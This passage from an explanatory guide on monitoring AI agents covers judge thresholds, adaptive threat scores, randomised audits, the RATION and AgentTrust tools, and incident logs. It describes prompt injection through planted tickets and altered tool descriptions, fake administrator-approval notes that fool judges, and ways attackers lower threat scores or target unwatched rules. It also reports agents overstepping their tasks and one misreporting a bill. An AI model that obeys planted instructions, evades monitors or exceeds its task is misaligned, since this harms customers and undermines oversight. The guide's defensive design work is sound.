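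Anthropic measured both sides of this tradeoff for auto mode. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents, the judge's quick first decision would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the written reasoning cut this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% is uncertain because the set of real cases is small, but adding the reasoning clearly let through some dangerous actions that the quick decision would have blocked.

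A later comparison by Anthropic is harder to interpret because it covered only sessions that a safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison could be wrong if the system missed more harm in one mode than in the other.

The signals used for triage determine what it misses. *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), from the open-source foundation CNCF, describes a team whose agents run hundreds of sessions a day. A program examines each finished session, and people review only those with loops, high costs or tool errors. This finds malfunctions with little effort, but it would miss the planted support ticket because nothing in that run malfunctions.

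### Adding checks as a run becomes more suspicious

An organisation can also change the amount of checking during a run. *QuadSentinel* does this with four components. It first translates written policies into facts that are either true or false and rules about how they may combine. "Do not publish sensitive information", for example, means that "this content is sensitive" and "this action makes it public" must not both be true. During a run:

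1. The **state tracker** updates the facts that seem relevant to the latest message or action.
2. The **threat watcher** updates a score for how suspiciously each agent has behaved.
3. The **policy verifier** looks for combinations of facts that break a rule.
4. The **referee** considers the evidence and the threat score, then allows or blocks the action.

Checking every fact at every step would be slow, so the state tracker selects the few whose descriptions best match the latest event. It adds any facts that the rules for the current tool require. As the threat score rises, the tracker checks more facts and the referee becomes stricter. The formula for the score is

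new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × risk of the latest step,

where α, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the score changes.

This makes the score slow to react to a quick attack. Suppose α is 0.8 and the score starts at 0. Even if the threat watcher gave the maximum risk of 1 to both the account lookup and the email in the planted-ticket attack, the score would be only 0.36 when the referee ruled on the email. An attacker with more time could lower the score by taking harmless steps, four of which would bring it from 0.36 to 0.15. A lower α would make the score both rise and fall faster.

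A low score can also count in an agent's favour. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent searches for information on illegal online markets, and the state tracker wrongly marks the search as illegal activity. The referee allows the search partly because the agent has a clean record. This avoids a false alarm, but the same leniency could miss an agent that has just read its first planted instruction, since its record is still clean.

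Yang and colleagues tested the system on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks and their harmless counterparts. It blocked 85.2% of the harmful tasks and 2.3% of the harmless ones. Without the threat watcher, it blocked 81.8% of the harmful tasks and 9.1% of the harmless ones, so the score seems to help the referee. The tracker always selected five facts, about 10% of the total, so the experiment did not test whether it helps to check more facts as the score rises.

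Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that it would. They varied how many facts the tracker selected:

| Share of facts selected | Harmful tasks blocked | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.1% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 85.2% | 2.3% |
| 15% | 84.7% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 85.2% | 7.4% |

Selecting more facts hardly changed how many harmful tasks the system blocked, but it usually made the system block more harmless ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant facts confuse the later components. The result may not hold for long runs, where a rule could depend on something that happened many steps earlier.

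Adaptive checking cannot add a check that nobody has written. In another example from the paper, an agent creates thousands of empty files to use up a computer's resources. No policy covers this, so the system allows it, though the threat score might eventually rise if the agent keeps going.

The retailer should therefore decide in advance which checks always run, and use the threat score only to add more. Every outgoing email that contains account details should get the customer data check, however trustworthy the run has looked so far. A rising score could trigger a more expensive step, such as having a person read the whole conversation.

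### Attackers who look for unwatched rules

If the division of the budget is fixed, attackers may target the rules that are monitored least. The retailer's cheapest plan, for example, does not monitor identity checks. If people discover that the agent will change an account without confirming who they are, the estimate of 20 violations a month will soon be far too low.

The problem arises only when somebody deliberately chooses which rule to break. An agent that is sometimes rude will not become ruder because the retailer stops monitoring tone. Anthropic says the incidents it describes from its own coding agents happened because the models took more initiative than the user wanted. A fixed division of the monitoring budget suits mistakes like these. The retailer's rules on customer data, refunds and identity are the most exposed to deliberate attack.

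Tests that use a fixed set of attacks provide little evidence about this problem. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, came closer to imitating an adaptive attacker by looking for attacks that auto mode missed. After Anthropic strengthened the system against those attacks, Apollo tried others that it had kept secret. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Searching for weaknesses helped, but a real attacker could search the strengthened system for new ones.

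Game theory suggests randomising part of the monitoring so attackers cannot know where it is safe to attack. Inspection games model an inspector who cannot check everything and an opponent who wants to break a rule without getting caught. Security games extend this to several targets with different values.

Suppose an impostor can cheat the retailer in two ways. Changing the email address on a customer's account costs the retailer $1,500, and redirecting an order costs it $500. The retailer can afford to check only one kind of request in any hour, and for now the check always works. The impostor knows how often the retailer checks each kind but not which it is checking now. The retailer's loss per attempt is:

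| | Impostor changes the email address | Impostor redirects an order |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer checks email changes | $0 | $500 |
| Retailer checks redirected orders | $1,500 | $0 |

If the retailer always checks email changes, which are the greater risk, the impostor redirects orders and each attempt costs $500. Suppose the retailer instead chooses at random each hour and checks email changes with probability p. An attempt to change an email address then costs it an average of $1,500 × (1 − p), and an attempt to redirect an order costs $500 × p. The retailer does best when the two are equal and the impostor gains nothing by switching:

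1,500 × (1 − p) = 500 × p, so p = 0.75.

Each attempt now costs the retailer an average of $375, whichever kind the impostor chooses. Splitting the hours evenly would be worse than not randomising, because the impostor would always choose the email address, which would cost an average of $750. So the retailer still needs estimates of loss to set the odds.

Randomising helps much less when the check is unreliable. If the check stops only 70% of the attempts it examines, as the retailer's identity check does, the best plan is to check email changes about 96% of the time. Each attempt then costs the retailer $487.50, hardly less than the $500 it would cost if email changes were always checked. The retailer would gain more from a better check than from randomising.

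Random checks can also persuade attackers to give up. An attacker who gains g from a successful attempt and loses f when caught should stop if the probability of getting caught is greater than

g ÷ (g + f).

Suppose impostors gain $300 when they succeed and lose $1,200 when the retailer catches them, because it cancels their other orders. They break even if they have a 20% chance of getting caught. Since the identity check catches 70% of violations, the retailer would need to check about 29% of runs, chosen at random, to raise the chance above 20%. At 40 cents a run, this would cost about $1,150 a month, compared with $4,000 for checking them all.

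Someone who risks only a free account under a false name is much harder to deter. If getting caught costs that person $15, the retailer would have to catch more than 95% of attempts, which its check cannot do even if it examines every run. Deterrence also fails if attackers have no idea how often the retailer checks, so it may help to announce that it checks runs at random without saying which ones.

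The retailer has no reason to randomise its refund and deletion checks, which cost little and stop every violation. It can also keep the customer data check on every run, since the benefit easily exceeds the cost. It should spend the random part of the budget on expensive checks that it cannot afford on every run, such as the identity check.

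## Setting thresholds and choosing the response

A threshold is the point on a score at which the response changes, for example from allowing an action to blocking it. The best threshold depends on how much harm a violation would do, how much harm interrupting legitimate work would do, and how often the monitor's alarms are right. The a priori score for a rule includes an estimate of the harm from a violation. The monitor produces its own score during the run. Ideally this is the probability that a particular action breaks the rule, but designers mostly use grades, round numbers or percentiles of past behaviour instead.

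### From a score to a response

A monitor can respond to an action in five ways:

| Response | What happens | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action goes ahead | A violation is unlikely or would cost little |
| Hold | The action waits while the agent reconsiders or a slower check runs | The first check is quick but often wrong |
| Ask | The action waits for a person's decision | A person can tell, and there are few cases |
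| Block | The action does not happen, but the run continues | The agent can finish the task another way |
| Stop | The whole run ends | An attacker may be steering the agent |

Different systems use these words differently. In the design by Kaptein and colleagues, "block" ends the whole run, while "steer" covers asking a person, alerting somebody and giving the agent a hint. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Its verdicts are allow, warn, block and review, and an action that gets a warning still goes ahead. MI9 has its own levels of containment. Before buying a monitor, an organisation should find out what each verdict does to the action.

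Blocking one action is less disruptive than stopping the run, but a blocked agent may try something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports an experiment that ran 389 simulated tasks with and without a monitor while attackers tried to hijack the agent. The stricter of two monitors prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was running. The more lenient monitor prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running, so it may have had no real benefit. Agents vary from run to run, so chance could explain some of the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor.

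We cannot predict from logs of unmonitored runs how an agent will react to a block. The same paper proves this with two hypothetical systems that behave identically until the first block, after which one ends safely and the other attempts a new violation. Stopping the run is therefore safer if the retailer's agent has read a planted support ticket, because the ticket's instruction is still in the agent's context. Blocking the payment is enough if the agent has only proposed too large a refund.

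### When blocking costs less than allowing

Suppose the monitor estimates that an action has a probability p of breaking a rule. A violation costs L on average, and blocking a harmless action costs C in staff time and annoyed customers. The expected costs are

cost of allowing = p × L

cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C

Blocking is cheaper when

p > C ÷ (C + L).

*What Can Be Enforced?* gives a more general rule, with an extra term that compares what is likely to happen after a block and after an approval. The simpler rule assumes that any difference between the two doesn't matter.

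If blocking a harmless action costs the retailer $10, its thresholds are:

| Rule | Loss per violation | Block when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | $20,000 | 0.05% |
| Deletion | $5,000 | 0.2% |
| Identity checks | $1,000 | 1% |
| Refunds | $400 | 2.4% |
| Tone | $5 | 67% |

Using a single threshold for every rule would be a serious mistake. A 50% threshold, for example, would allow an email with a 40% chance of leaking customer data, even though the expected loss is $8,000 from sending it and only $6 from blocking it. The thresholds for refunds and deletion matter less, because a program can determine for certain whether a payment exceeds the limit or a call deletes a record.

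A third option is to ask a person to review the action. Suppose a review costs $2 and the reviewer is always right. For identity checks, a review is then the cheapest option when the probability of a violation is between 0.2% and 80%. Below that range, the review costs more than the expected loss from allowing the action, and above it, a violation is so likely that blocking the action costs less on average than reviewing it.

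The range of probabilities at which review is the cheapest choice shrinks as reviewers become less reliable, and it can disappear. In the test of Claude Code described earlier, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the retailer's staff did no better, an identity case with a 1% chance of being a violation would cost $10 to allow, $9.90 to block and $10.64 to review. Review would not be the cheapest choice at any probability. An organisation that sends borderline cases to people should therefore measure how many violations its reviewers catch, since it might do better to block those cases automatically.

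### When violations are rare

Most alarms about a rare violation are false, even when the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose the retailer's identity check catches 70% of violations and flags 2% of harmless runs. In a month with 10,000 runs and 20 violations, it produces:

| | Violations | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | about 200 |
| Not flagged | 6 | about 9,780 |

Of the 214 flagged runs, 14 contain a violation. A flag therefore raises the probability of a violation from 0.2% to 6.5%, well above the 1% threshold for blocking. Blocking all the flagged runs would cost about $2,000 in interrupted work and prevent $14,000 in losses. Sending them to staff would cost $428 and prevent the same losses if the staff judged every case correctly. The earlier estimate that this check prevents 70% of the loss also assumes that they do. If the staff caught only 13.6% of the violations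 they saw, they would prevent about $1,900 in losses.

The share of alarms that are correct is a poor guide to whether they are worth acting on. The customer data check catches 80% of violations. If it also flags 2% of harmless runs, it will raise about 200 false alarms for every 1.6 correct ones, but blocking all the flagged runs would cost $2,000 and prevent $32,000 in losses. With the same false alarm rate, 70% of a tone check's alarms would be correct, because rudeness is common. Blocking those replies would cost $1,900 and prevent $2,250 in losses, and the $350 difference is much less than the $2,000 needed to run the check.

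The retailer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.14% for half of the identity alarms to be correct. It also needs to know whether a monitor's published false alarm rate applies to each run or to each action. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will flag 33% of harmless runs of 20 actions.

The same arithmetic applies to Claude Code's auto mode, where adding written reasoning cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the change prevents about 81 false blocks per 1,000 actions and lets through an extra 0.1 dangerous actions. The change is worthwhile unless a dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. The actual ratio may be well below that for a user editing a personal project and well above it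 for a company whose agent can reach a production database. The break-even point is approximate because the 17% is uncertain.

### What a threshold can achieve

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves two results about the limits of monitoring. The first concerns exact checks, in which the monitor always knows the facts that the rule depends on. An exact check can prevent every violation without interrupting a compliant run, but only if the rule forbids something rather than requiring it, and the monitor can tell from the run so far whether the next action would break the rule. A limit on the total refunded per order meets both conditions.

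A monitor cannot reliably enforce a rule that the agent must eventually confirm every payment, because when the agent proposes a payment, the monitor cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. It cannot take the money back if it allows the payment, and blocking the payment may interrupt a run that would have complied.

The second result is about monitors that make mistakes. For any share of violations that an organisation is willing to miss, there is a minimum share of harmless actions that it will have to block by mistake. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but no threshold or combination of judges can do better than this minimum with the same information. If the retailer's identity check sees only tool calls, for example, giving it the conversation as well may help more than adjusting it further. The paper applies an established result from statistics,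 the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to agents. The result assumes that blocking an action does not change what the agent does next.

Real judges can fail to offer a useful tradeoff between missing violations and blocking harmless instructions. The paper tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. It set each threshold by conformal calibration, a method that uses known violations to keep the average miss rate below a target. With a target of 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B model missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With a target of 5%, the thresholds for all 23 judges blocked every instruction.

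The result for the 5% target is weak evidence about the judges, because the method needs at least 19 known violations to guarantee a 5% miss rate. The experiment split its 35 violations in half, so it had only 17 or 18 each time. The retailer would also struggle to reach 19. It expects two customer data violations a month, so collecting that many would take almost ten months even if it found every one. It could reach 19 sooner by planting violations, but the guarantee holds only if the planted ones resemble the real ones.

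Attackers can also undermine a threshold that works well on ordinary violations. The researchers added a short note to the text the judge read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. For 8 of the 11 judges in this test, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

In 949 simulated runs, the stricter of the two monitors described above reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected task completion, but attacks fell only to 3.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. An organisation comparing monitors should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold it would actually use, because a single accuracy figure can hide either one.

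### Combining several rules

One action can match several rules, so a monitor needs a way to turn several scores into one response. AgentTrust compares each action with 170 rules, each with a verdict and a risk level, and takes the strictest verdict and the highest risk level among the rules that match. It also undoes nine common ways of disguising a command and checks every version. Because it uses the most severe result across all versions, the extra checks can reveal new risks without hiding any already found.

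Yang reports that AgentTrust gave the correct verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios and the correct risk level in 73.7%. On a separate set of 630 scenarios, it gave the correct verdict in 96.7%, but only after Yang had added rules for some of the cases it had missed. More than half of those 630 scenarios were attacks, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary work. The correct verdict was never "review" in either set, so the tests also do not show whether AgentTrust refers cases to a person at the right times.

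Taking the highest severity ignores how many rules raise a concern. Twenty mild concerns lead to the same response as one. Kaptein and colleagues instead treat each rule's score as a probability of violation and combine them with the formula

combined score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If twenty rules each give a probability of 5%, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The highest single score is still 5%.

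The formula gives the probability that the action breaks at least one rule only if the violations are independent, an assumption that the paper does not state. With twenty rules at 5% each, the true probability could be as low as 5%, if all the violations depend on the same suspicious fact and occur together, or as high as 100%, if no two can occur together. If the retailer's overlapping rules on customer data and identity each get a probability of 30%, the formula returns 51%, even though the two monitors may have detected the same thing.

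The retailer can add up expected losses without assuming that rule violations are independent. It multiplies each rule's probability of being broken by the resulting loss, then sums the results, making sure not to count the same harm under two rules. An action with a 5% chance of breaking each of twenty rules, at $5 per violation, has an expected loss of $5. An email with a 5% chance of leaking customer data has an expected loss of $1,000. The combined score, however, ranks the action far above the email, at 64% compared with 5%. Kaptein and colleagues say costs would be simple to include, but leave them out of their formula.

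The proposed system also adds up the agents' combined scores to keep the whole fleet within the risk budget described earlier. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation accepts an average of 0.1 rule-breaking tasks finishing at any moment. The proposal does not specify which tasks to stop when the total reaches the budget.

The budget has two weaknesses. First, it counts only the score at the last step of each task, but some of the proposed rules score only the action the agent is about to take. If an agent sent confidential data outside the company and then finished with a harmless lookup, the rule on leaks would add nothing to the total. Second, the budget counts every violation equally. Of the 553 violations the retailer expects each month, 500 are rudeness, so the retailer could meet its budget by making the agent more polite while customer data continued to leak. A budget in dollars would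 avoid this second problem.

The more basic problem is that the scores are not yet probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the Kyvvu product they describe produces severity grades that nobody has compared with actual rates of violation. One of their example rules scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has seen, regardless of the recipient, so data at 80% of the maximum sensitivity gives 0.8. Another gives a score that rises steadily with the number of steps, reaching 0.5 halfway to the limit. The formula combines these into 0.9, but that does not mean the action has a 90% chance of breaking a rule. Until an organisation has calibrated its scores, taking the highest severity is safer because it does not require the scores to be probabilities.

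### Thresholds based on past runs

An organisation without reliable probabilities can base its thresholds on how agents normally behave. RATION, which Du and colleagues published in October 2026, does this for attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads. It tracks several quantities separately and does not combine them into one score. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, a language model assigns the user's request to a category of similar tasks. It also extracts any limits that the user stated, such as a named email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or no more than three emails.
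2. The category provides a list of allowed tools, which includes every tool that agents used in harmless past runs of that kind.
3. The category also provides thresholds for the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone, and the number of tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless past runs.
4. During the run, ordinary code checks each proposed call. If the call exceeds one of the user's limits or uses a tool that is not on the list, the code blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
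5. If the call takes the run past a threshold, the code holds it and tells the agent to reread the request and reconsider. The agent may propose the same call again.
6. After each of these interventions, the threshold rises to 1.5 times its previous level so that the agent does not face the same objection at every step.

A 95th-percentile threshold fixes the false alarm rate, regardless of how many attacks it catches. If new runs resemble the old ones, about 5% of harmless runs will exceed each threshold. For the retailer, that means about 500 runs a month per threshold. This would be a lot for its staff to review, but it is manageable when the agent reconsiders instead. Du and colleagues suggest that systems that interrupt users could use a higher threshold, such as the 99th percentile.

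A request to reconsider does not stop an agent that proposes the same action again. Suppose 95% of the retailer's harmless runs make no more than three changes, so the threshold starts at 3, and a planted instruction tells the agent to pay one small refund after another. The code would hold the fourth, fifth and seventh payments, raising the threshold each time, to 4.5, 6.75 and then about 10. An agent that proposed each held payment again could make ten payments with only three interventions. The retailer therefore still needs its hard limit on the total refunded per order.

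Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks:

| Test set | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

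The changes in task completion when there was no attack are all within the margins of error. This is a much better tradeoff than removing tools. On DTap, the hardest of the four sets, a defence that filtered the agent's tools cut successful attacks to 11.2%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.7% to 29.0%. RATION's results on DTap varied by type of work. Successful attacks fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medical tasks.

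Most of the protection came from the user's own limits and the list of tools. To find this out, Du and colleagues added RATION's controls one at a time, using DTap's telecommunications tasks and AgentDyn:

| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecoms | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
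| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also the list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also the thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The thresholds did not reduce attacks on the telecommunications tasks. On AgentDyn, they prevented most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Their exact level seemed to make little difference. Moving them between the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the highest value in past runs changed the attack rate by less than half a percentage point on either set of tasks. The 95th percentile is therefore a reasonable default, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer it over the other two.

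The thresholds may be more useful when an agent goes beyond its task without an attacker's influence. In another test, web pages returned errors, and the agent sometimes responded by probing parts of the site that the user had not mentioned. Without a defence, it behaved unsafely in 10 of 12 tasks with missing pages and 2 of 18 tasks in which the site limited its requests. With RATION, it did so in none. The test measured task completion only in runs without errors, so it does not show whether the agent still did anything useful when errors occurred.

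Attackers who could study RATION did better against it. On the telecommunications tasks, the best of three adaptive methods succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. Two of the adaptive methods learned from repeated attempts, and all their successful attacks altered the descriptions the agent reads to learn what its tools do. In one case, the agent followed an instruction in a false description to round a bill up, and reported $80.00 instead of $75.89. RATION did not detect this because it checks tool calls, not what the agent tells the user. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the success rate of both methods to 1.2%.

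RATION also needs past runs that resemble future ones. In the main experiments, these came from other tasks in the same test set, probably a closer match than most organisations would have. When Du and colleagues used artificial requests instead, attacks remained rare, but the share of ASB tasks completed without an attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. A retailer launching its first agent could face a similar loss. Du and colleagues also note that RATION has little to check when a tool accepts free-form commands, and that some kinds of work will need quantities other than calls and tokens. All of the researchers list an affiliation with Perplexity, which develops AI agents, and nobody has yet published an independent test of RATION.

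### Writing the thresholds down

Writing thresholds in a form that both people and programs can read makes it easier to find mistakes in them. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a standard file for this purpose, which lists an agent's rules, the evidence it must record and the targets it must meet. One example covers a bank's payment agent in the UK:

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
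| Allow | All of these: the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device's trust score is at least 0.5, there is no sanctions match, the amount is no more than £2,000, and the customer has paid this recipient before |
| Ask a person | Any of these: the risk score is 0.70 or more, the payment is £1,000 or more to a new recipient, the device's trust score is below 0.5, the location does not match, or the recipient's screening score is at least 0.6 but below 0.8 |
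| Refuse | Any of these: the customer has not passed identity checks, there is a sanctions match, the bank suspects a money-laundering account, or a check for tampering has failed |

These conditions do not settle every case. A payment of £500 to a new recipient meets none of them, and neither does an otherwise ordinary payment of £5,000 to a familiar one. A small payment made from an unexpected location to a familiar recipient meets both the conditions for allowing it and those for asking a person. The card has other rules that may cover these cases. Mavračić provides a program that checks whether a card is complete and consistent in form, but the checks listed in the paper would not find an amount that no rule covers. An organisation should therefore also test its rules with values just above and below each threshold.

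The bank example doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.70 or report any results from using it, but it does set targets that would help the bank check whether the threshold is right. Over 30 days, no more than 1% of payment attempts should break the policy, and staff should handle 95% of the cases sent to them within the agreed time. Three events require an immediate review however rarely they happen: a transfer without identity checks, a transfer to a sanctioned party, and an override without two people's approval.

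The retailer can write down its own responses in the same way:

| Rule | What triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | The judge flags an outgoing email | Hold the email and ask a person; block it if nobody answers |
| Identity checks | The judge flags a request to change an account | Hold the change and ask a person; block it if nobody answers |
| Refunds | The order's total would exceed the limit without approval | Hold the payment and ask a person |
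| Deletion | The agent tries to delete a record | Block the call and stop the run |
| Tone | A reply seems rude | Allow the reply and review it later |

The retailer's agent has no deletion tool, so an attempt to delete a record is a sign that something has gone wrong, and stopping the run does little harm.

The written policy also has to cover failures of the monitor. Kaptein and colleagues argue that where a regulator requires the controls, the system should block everything if the monitor is unavailable. AgentTrust sends an action for review when the program crashes or its model judge does not respond, but by default it allows any action that matches none of its rules or risk patterns. In RATION, if the language model twice fails to extract the user's limits in a valid form, the run goes ahead without them. That could remove most of the protection, since those limits prevented most of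 the attacks in the tests. The retailer could sensibly block outgoing emails during a failure, because a leak would do so much harm, and still let the agent answer questions about opening hours.

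## Recording incidents and auditing at random

To test its risk scores, an organisation needs a record of violations, a count of the runs in which they could have happened, and random audits. A log of known violations is not enough, because its contents depend on where the organisation looked. A rule with no monitor will have fewer entries than one with a good monitor, even if the agent breaks it often.

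### What to record

The retailer should record every incident and near miss it learns of. Suppose a stranger persuades the agent to redirect someone else's order. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Identity checks | Links the case to the estimate it tests |
| Score at the time | Version 1: 20 violations per 10,000 runs, $1,000 each | Preserves the original prediction when the score changes |
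| Harm | $500, estimated | Tests the estimate of loss |
| How the retailer found it | Customer complaint | Separates what monitors, customers and audits find |
| Blocked? | No | Separates near misses from incidents |
| Dates | Happened on 3 March, found on 21 March | Shows how long violations go unnoticed |
| Agent | Model version, instructions and tools | Shows whether the agent has changed since |

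The retailer also needs a monthly count of runs, even for months without a violation. For some rules, it should separately count the runs where the rule applies. The agent can only break the refund rule in a run that involves a refund. If refund requests doubled after Christmas, violations would probably double too, even if the agent were as reliable as before.

Finding out why the agent broke a rule requires reconstructing the run. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend keeping all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, along with exact versions, tool errors and a log of changes to the system. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a study of attacks on agents that drew on 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) add records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and of who delegated work to whom.

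Logs this detailed contain customers' data, so the retailer cannot keep them forever. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch an attack that builds up gradually. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping all logs for an initial period and extending it where somebody needs to investigate. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years after detecting a violation. A random audit needs runs that nobody flagged, and a policy like this deletes those first, so the retailer should draw its audit sample before it deletes anything.

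*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for reporting incidents to an outside body. Reporters state whether dates and amounts are known, estimated or unknown, which is useful. The template has no fields for the number of runs, the risk score or how the reporter found the incident, so an organisation that adopts it for its own records should add them.

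### How monitoring distorts the log

Suppose the retailer runs only its refund, deletion and customer data checks. It predicted that the agent would break the identity rule 20 times a month, but the agent breaks it 50 times. No monitor checks for these violations and customers report only 5% of them, so two or three a month reach the log. The retailer would conclude that its estimate was about eight times too high, when it was less than half the true figure.

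The refund check catches every violation, so if the retailer's estimate of 30 attempts a month is right, the log will show all of them. The log would then seem to justify monitoring refunds but not identity checks, but only because the retailer had already chosen to monitor that way.

AI developers have had a similar experience. In the summer of 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test compromised another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

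Medical researchers use the term "verification bias" for a related error. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, so researchers know little about cancer in men with lower results. A study that counts only the men who had biopsies will overstate the share of cancers that the blood test detects.

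The retailer would make the same mistake if it used its log to judge the identity check. With 50 violations a month, a check that catches 70% finds 35 and misses 15, and customers report fewer than one of those 15. The catch rate calculated from the log would be 98%. Researchers often overlook this error in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias.

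The distortion can grow if an organisation uses its log to decide what to watch next. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this problem in predictive policing, where software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Police in Oakland, California, made about 200 times as many drug arrests in some neighbourhoods as elsewhere, although survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. When Lum and Isaac ran the arrest records through an algorithm published by the company PredPol, it selected the same neighbourhoods. When they then assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime, the algorithm predicted crime in those neighbourhoods with steadily increasing confidence.

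The Markup (2021) notes that this simulation did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that PredPol's founders later found similar arrest rates for people of colour whether software or human analysts chose the areas. That comparison doesn't show that either method was accurate, since analysts often rely on the same records as the software.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves mathematically how such a loop can run away. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day. The more crimes the officer has recorded in an area, the more likely the officer is to visit it next. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually visits only the second.

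Reports from residents reduce the error but do not remove it. Using estimates for two areas of Oakland, Ensign and colleagues calculate that the area with more crime should get 56.7% of patrols, but in their simulation it got all of them. If residents' reports count as much as the officer's discoveries and reflect the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives that area about 60%.

The retailer can't rely on its customers for such accurate reports, because someone who receives too large a refund has little reason to complain. User reports were also a poor guide to how often people on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, saw content that broke its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* and found that it correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

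If police visit one area 90% of the time, about 90% of their discoveries will come from it even when both areas have the same crime rate. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding 90% of the discoveries from that area and 10% from the other. An organisation that counts the agent runs it reads can instead divide the violations it finds by the number of runs read, so nine violations in 900 runs and one in 100 both give a rate of 1%.

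AI agents are easier to study than criminal defendants. When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court if released. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives this as an example of "selective labels". The usual statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of getting a label, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that human decisions rarely meet this condition. An organisation with complete logs can meet it by reading runs chosen at random.

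Blocked actions are an exception. If the retailer blocks an email to an unfamiliar address, staff can't tell from the log whether the address belonged to the customer. They could follow up a random sample of blocked actions, for example by contacting the customer, and record an estimate of the harm each would have caused.

### Designing a random audit

Every month, the retailer's staff read 1,000 runs chosen at random from all 10,000, regardless of their scores or whether a monitor flagged them. After three months, they have found 15 identity violations in 3,000 runs, or 50 per 10,000. At the estimated rate of 20 per 10,000, they would expect to find six, and would find 15 or more in only about one in 700 such audits. The retailer therefore has good reason to raise the identity score.

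**Sample size** determines how much an audit can show. At a true rate of 50 per 10,000, typical results would be:

| Runs read | Violations found | 95% range for the rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 16 to 117 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 28 to 82 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 37 to 66 |

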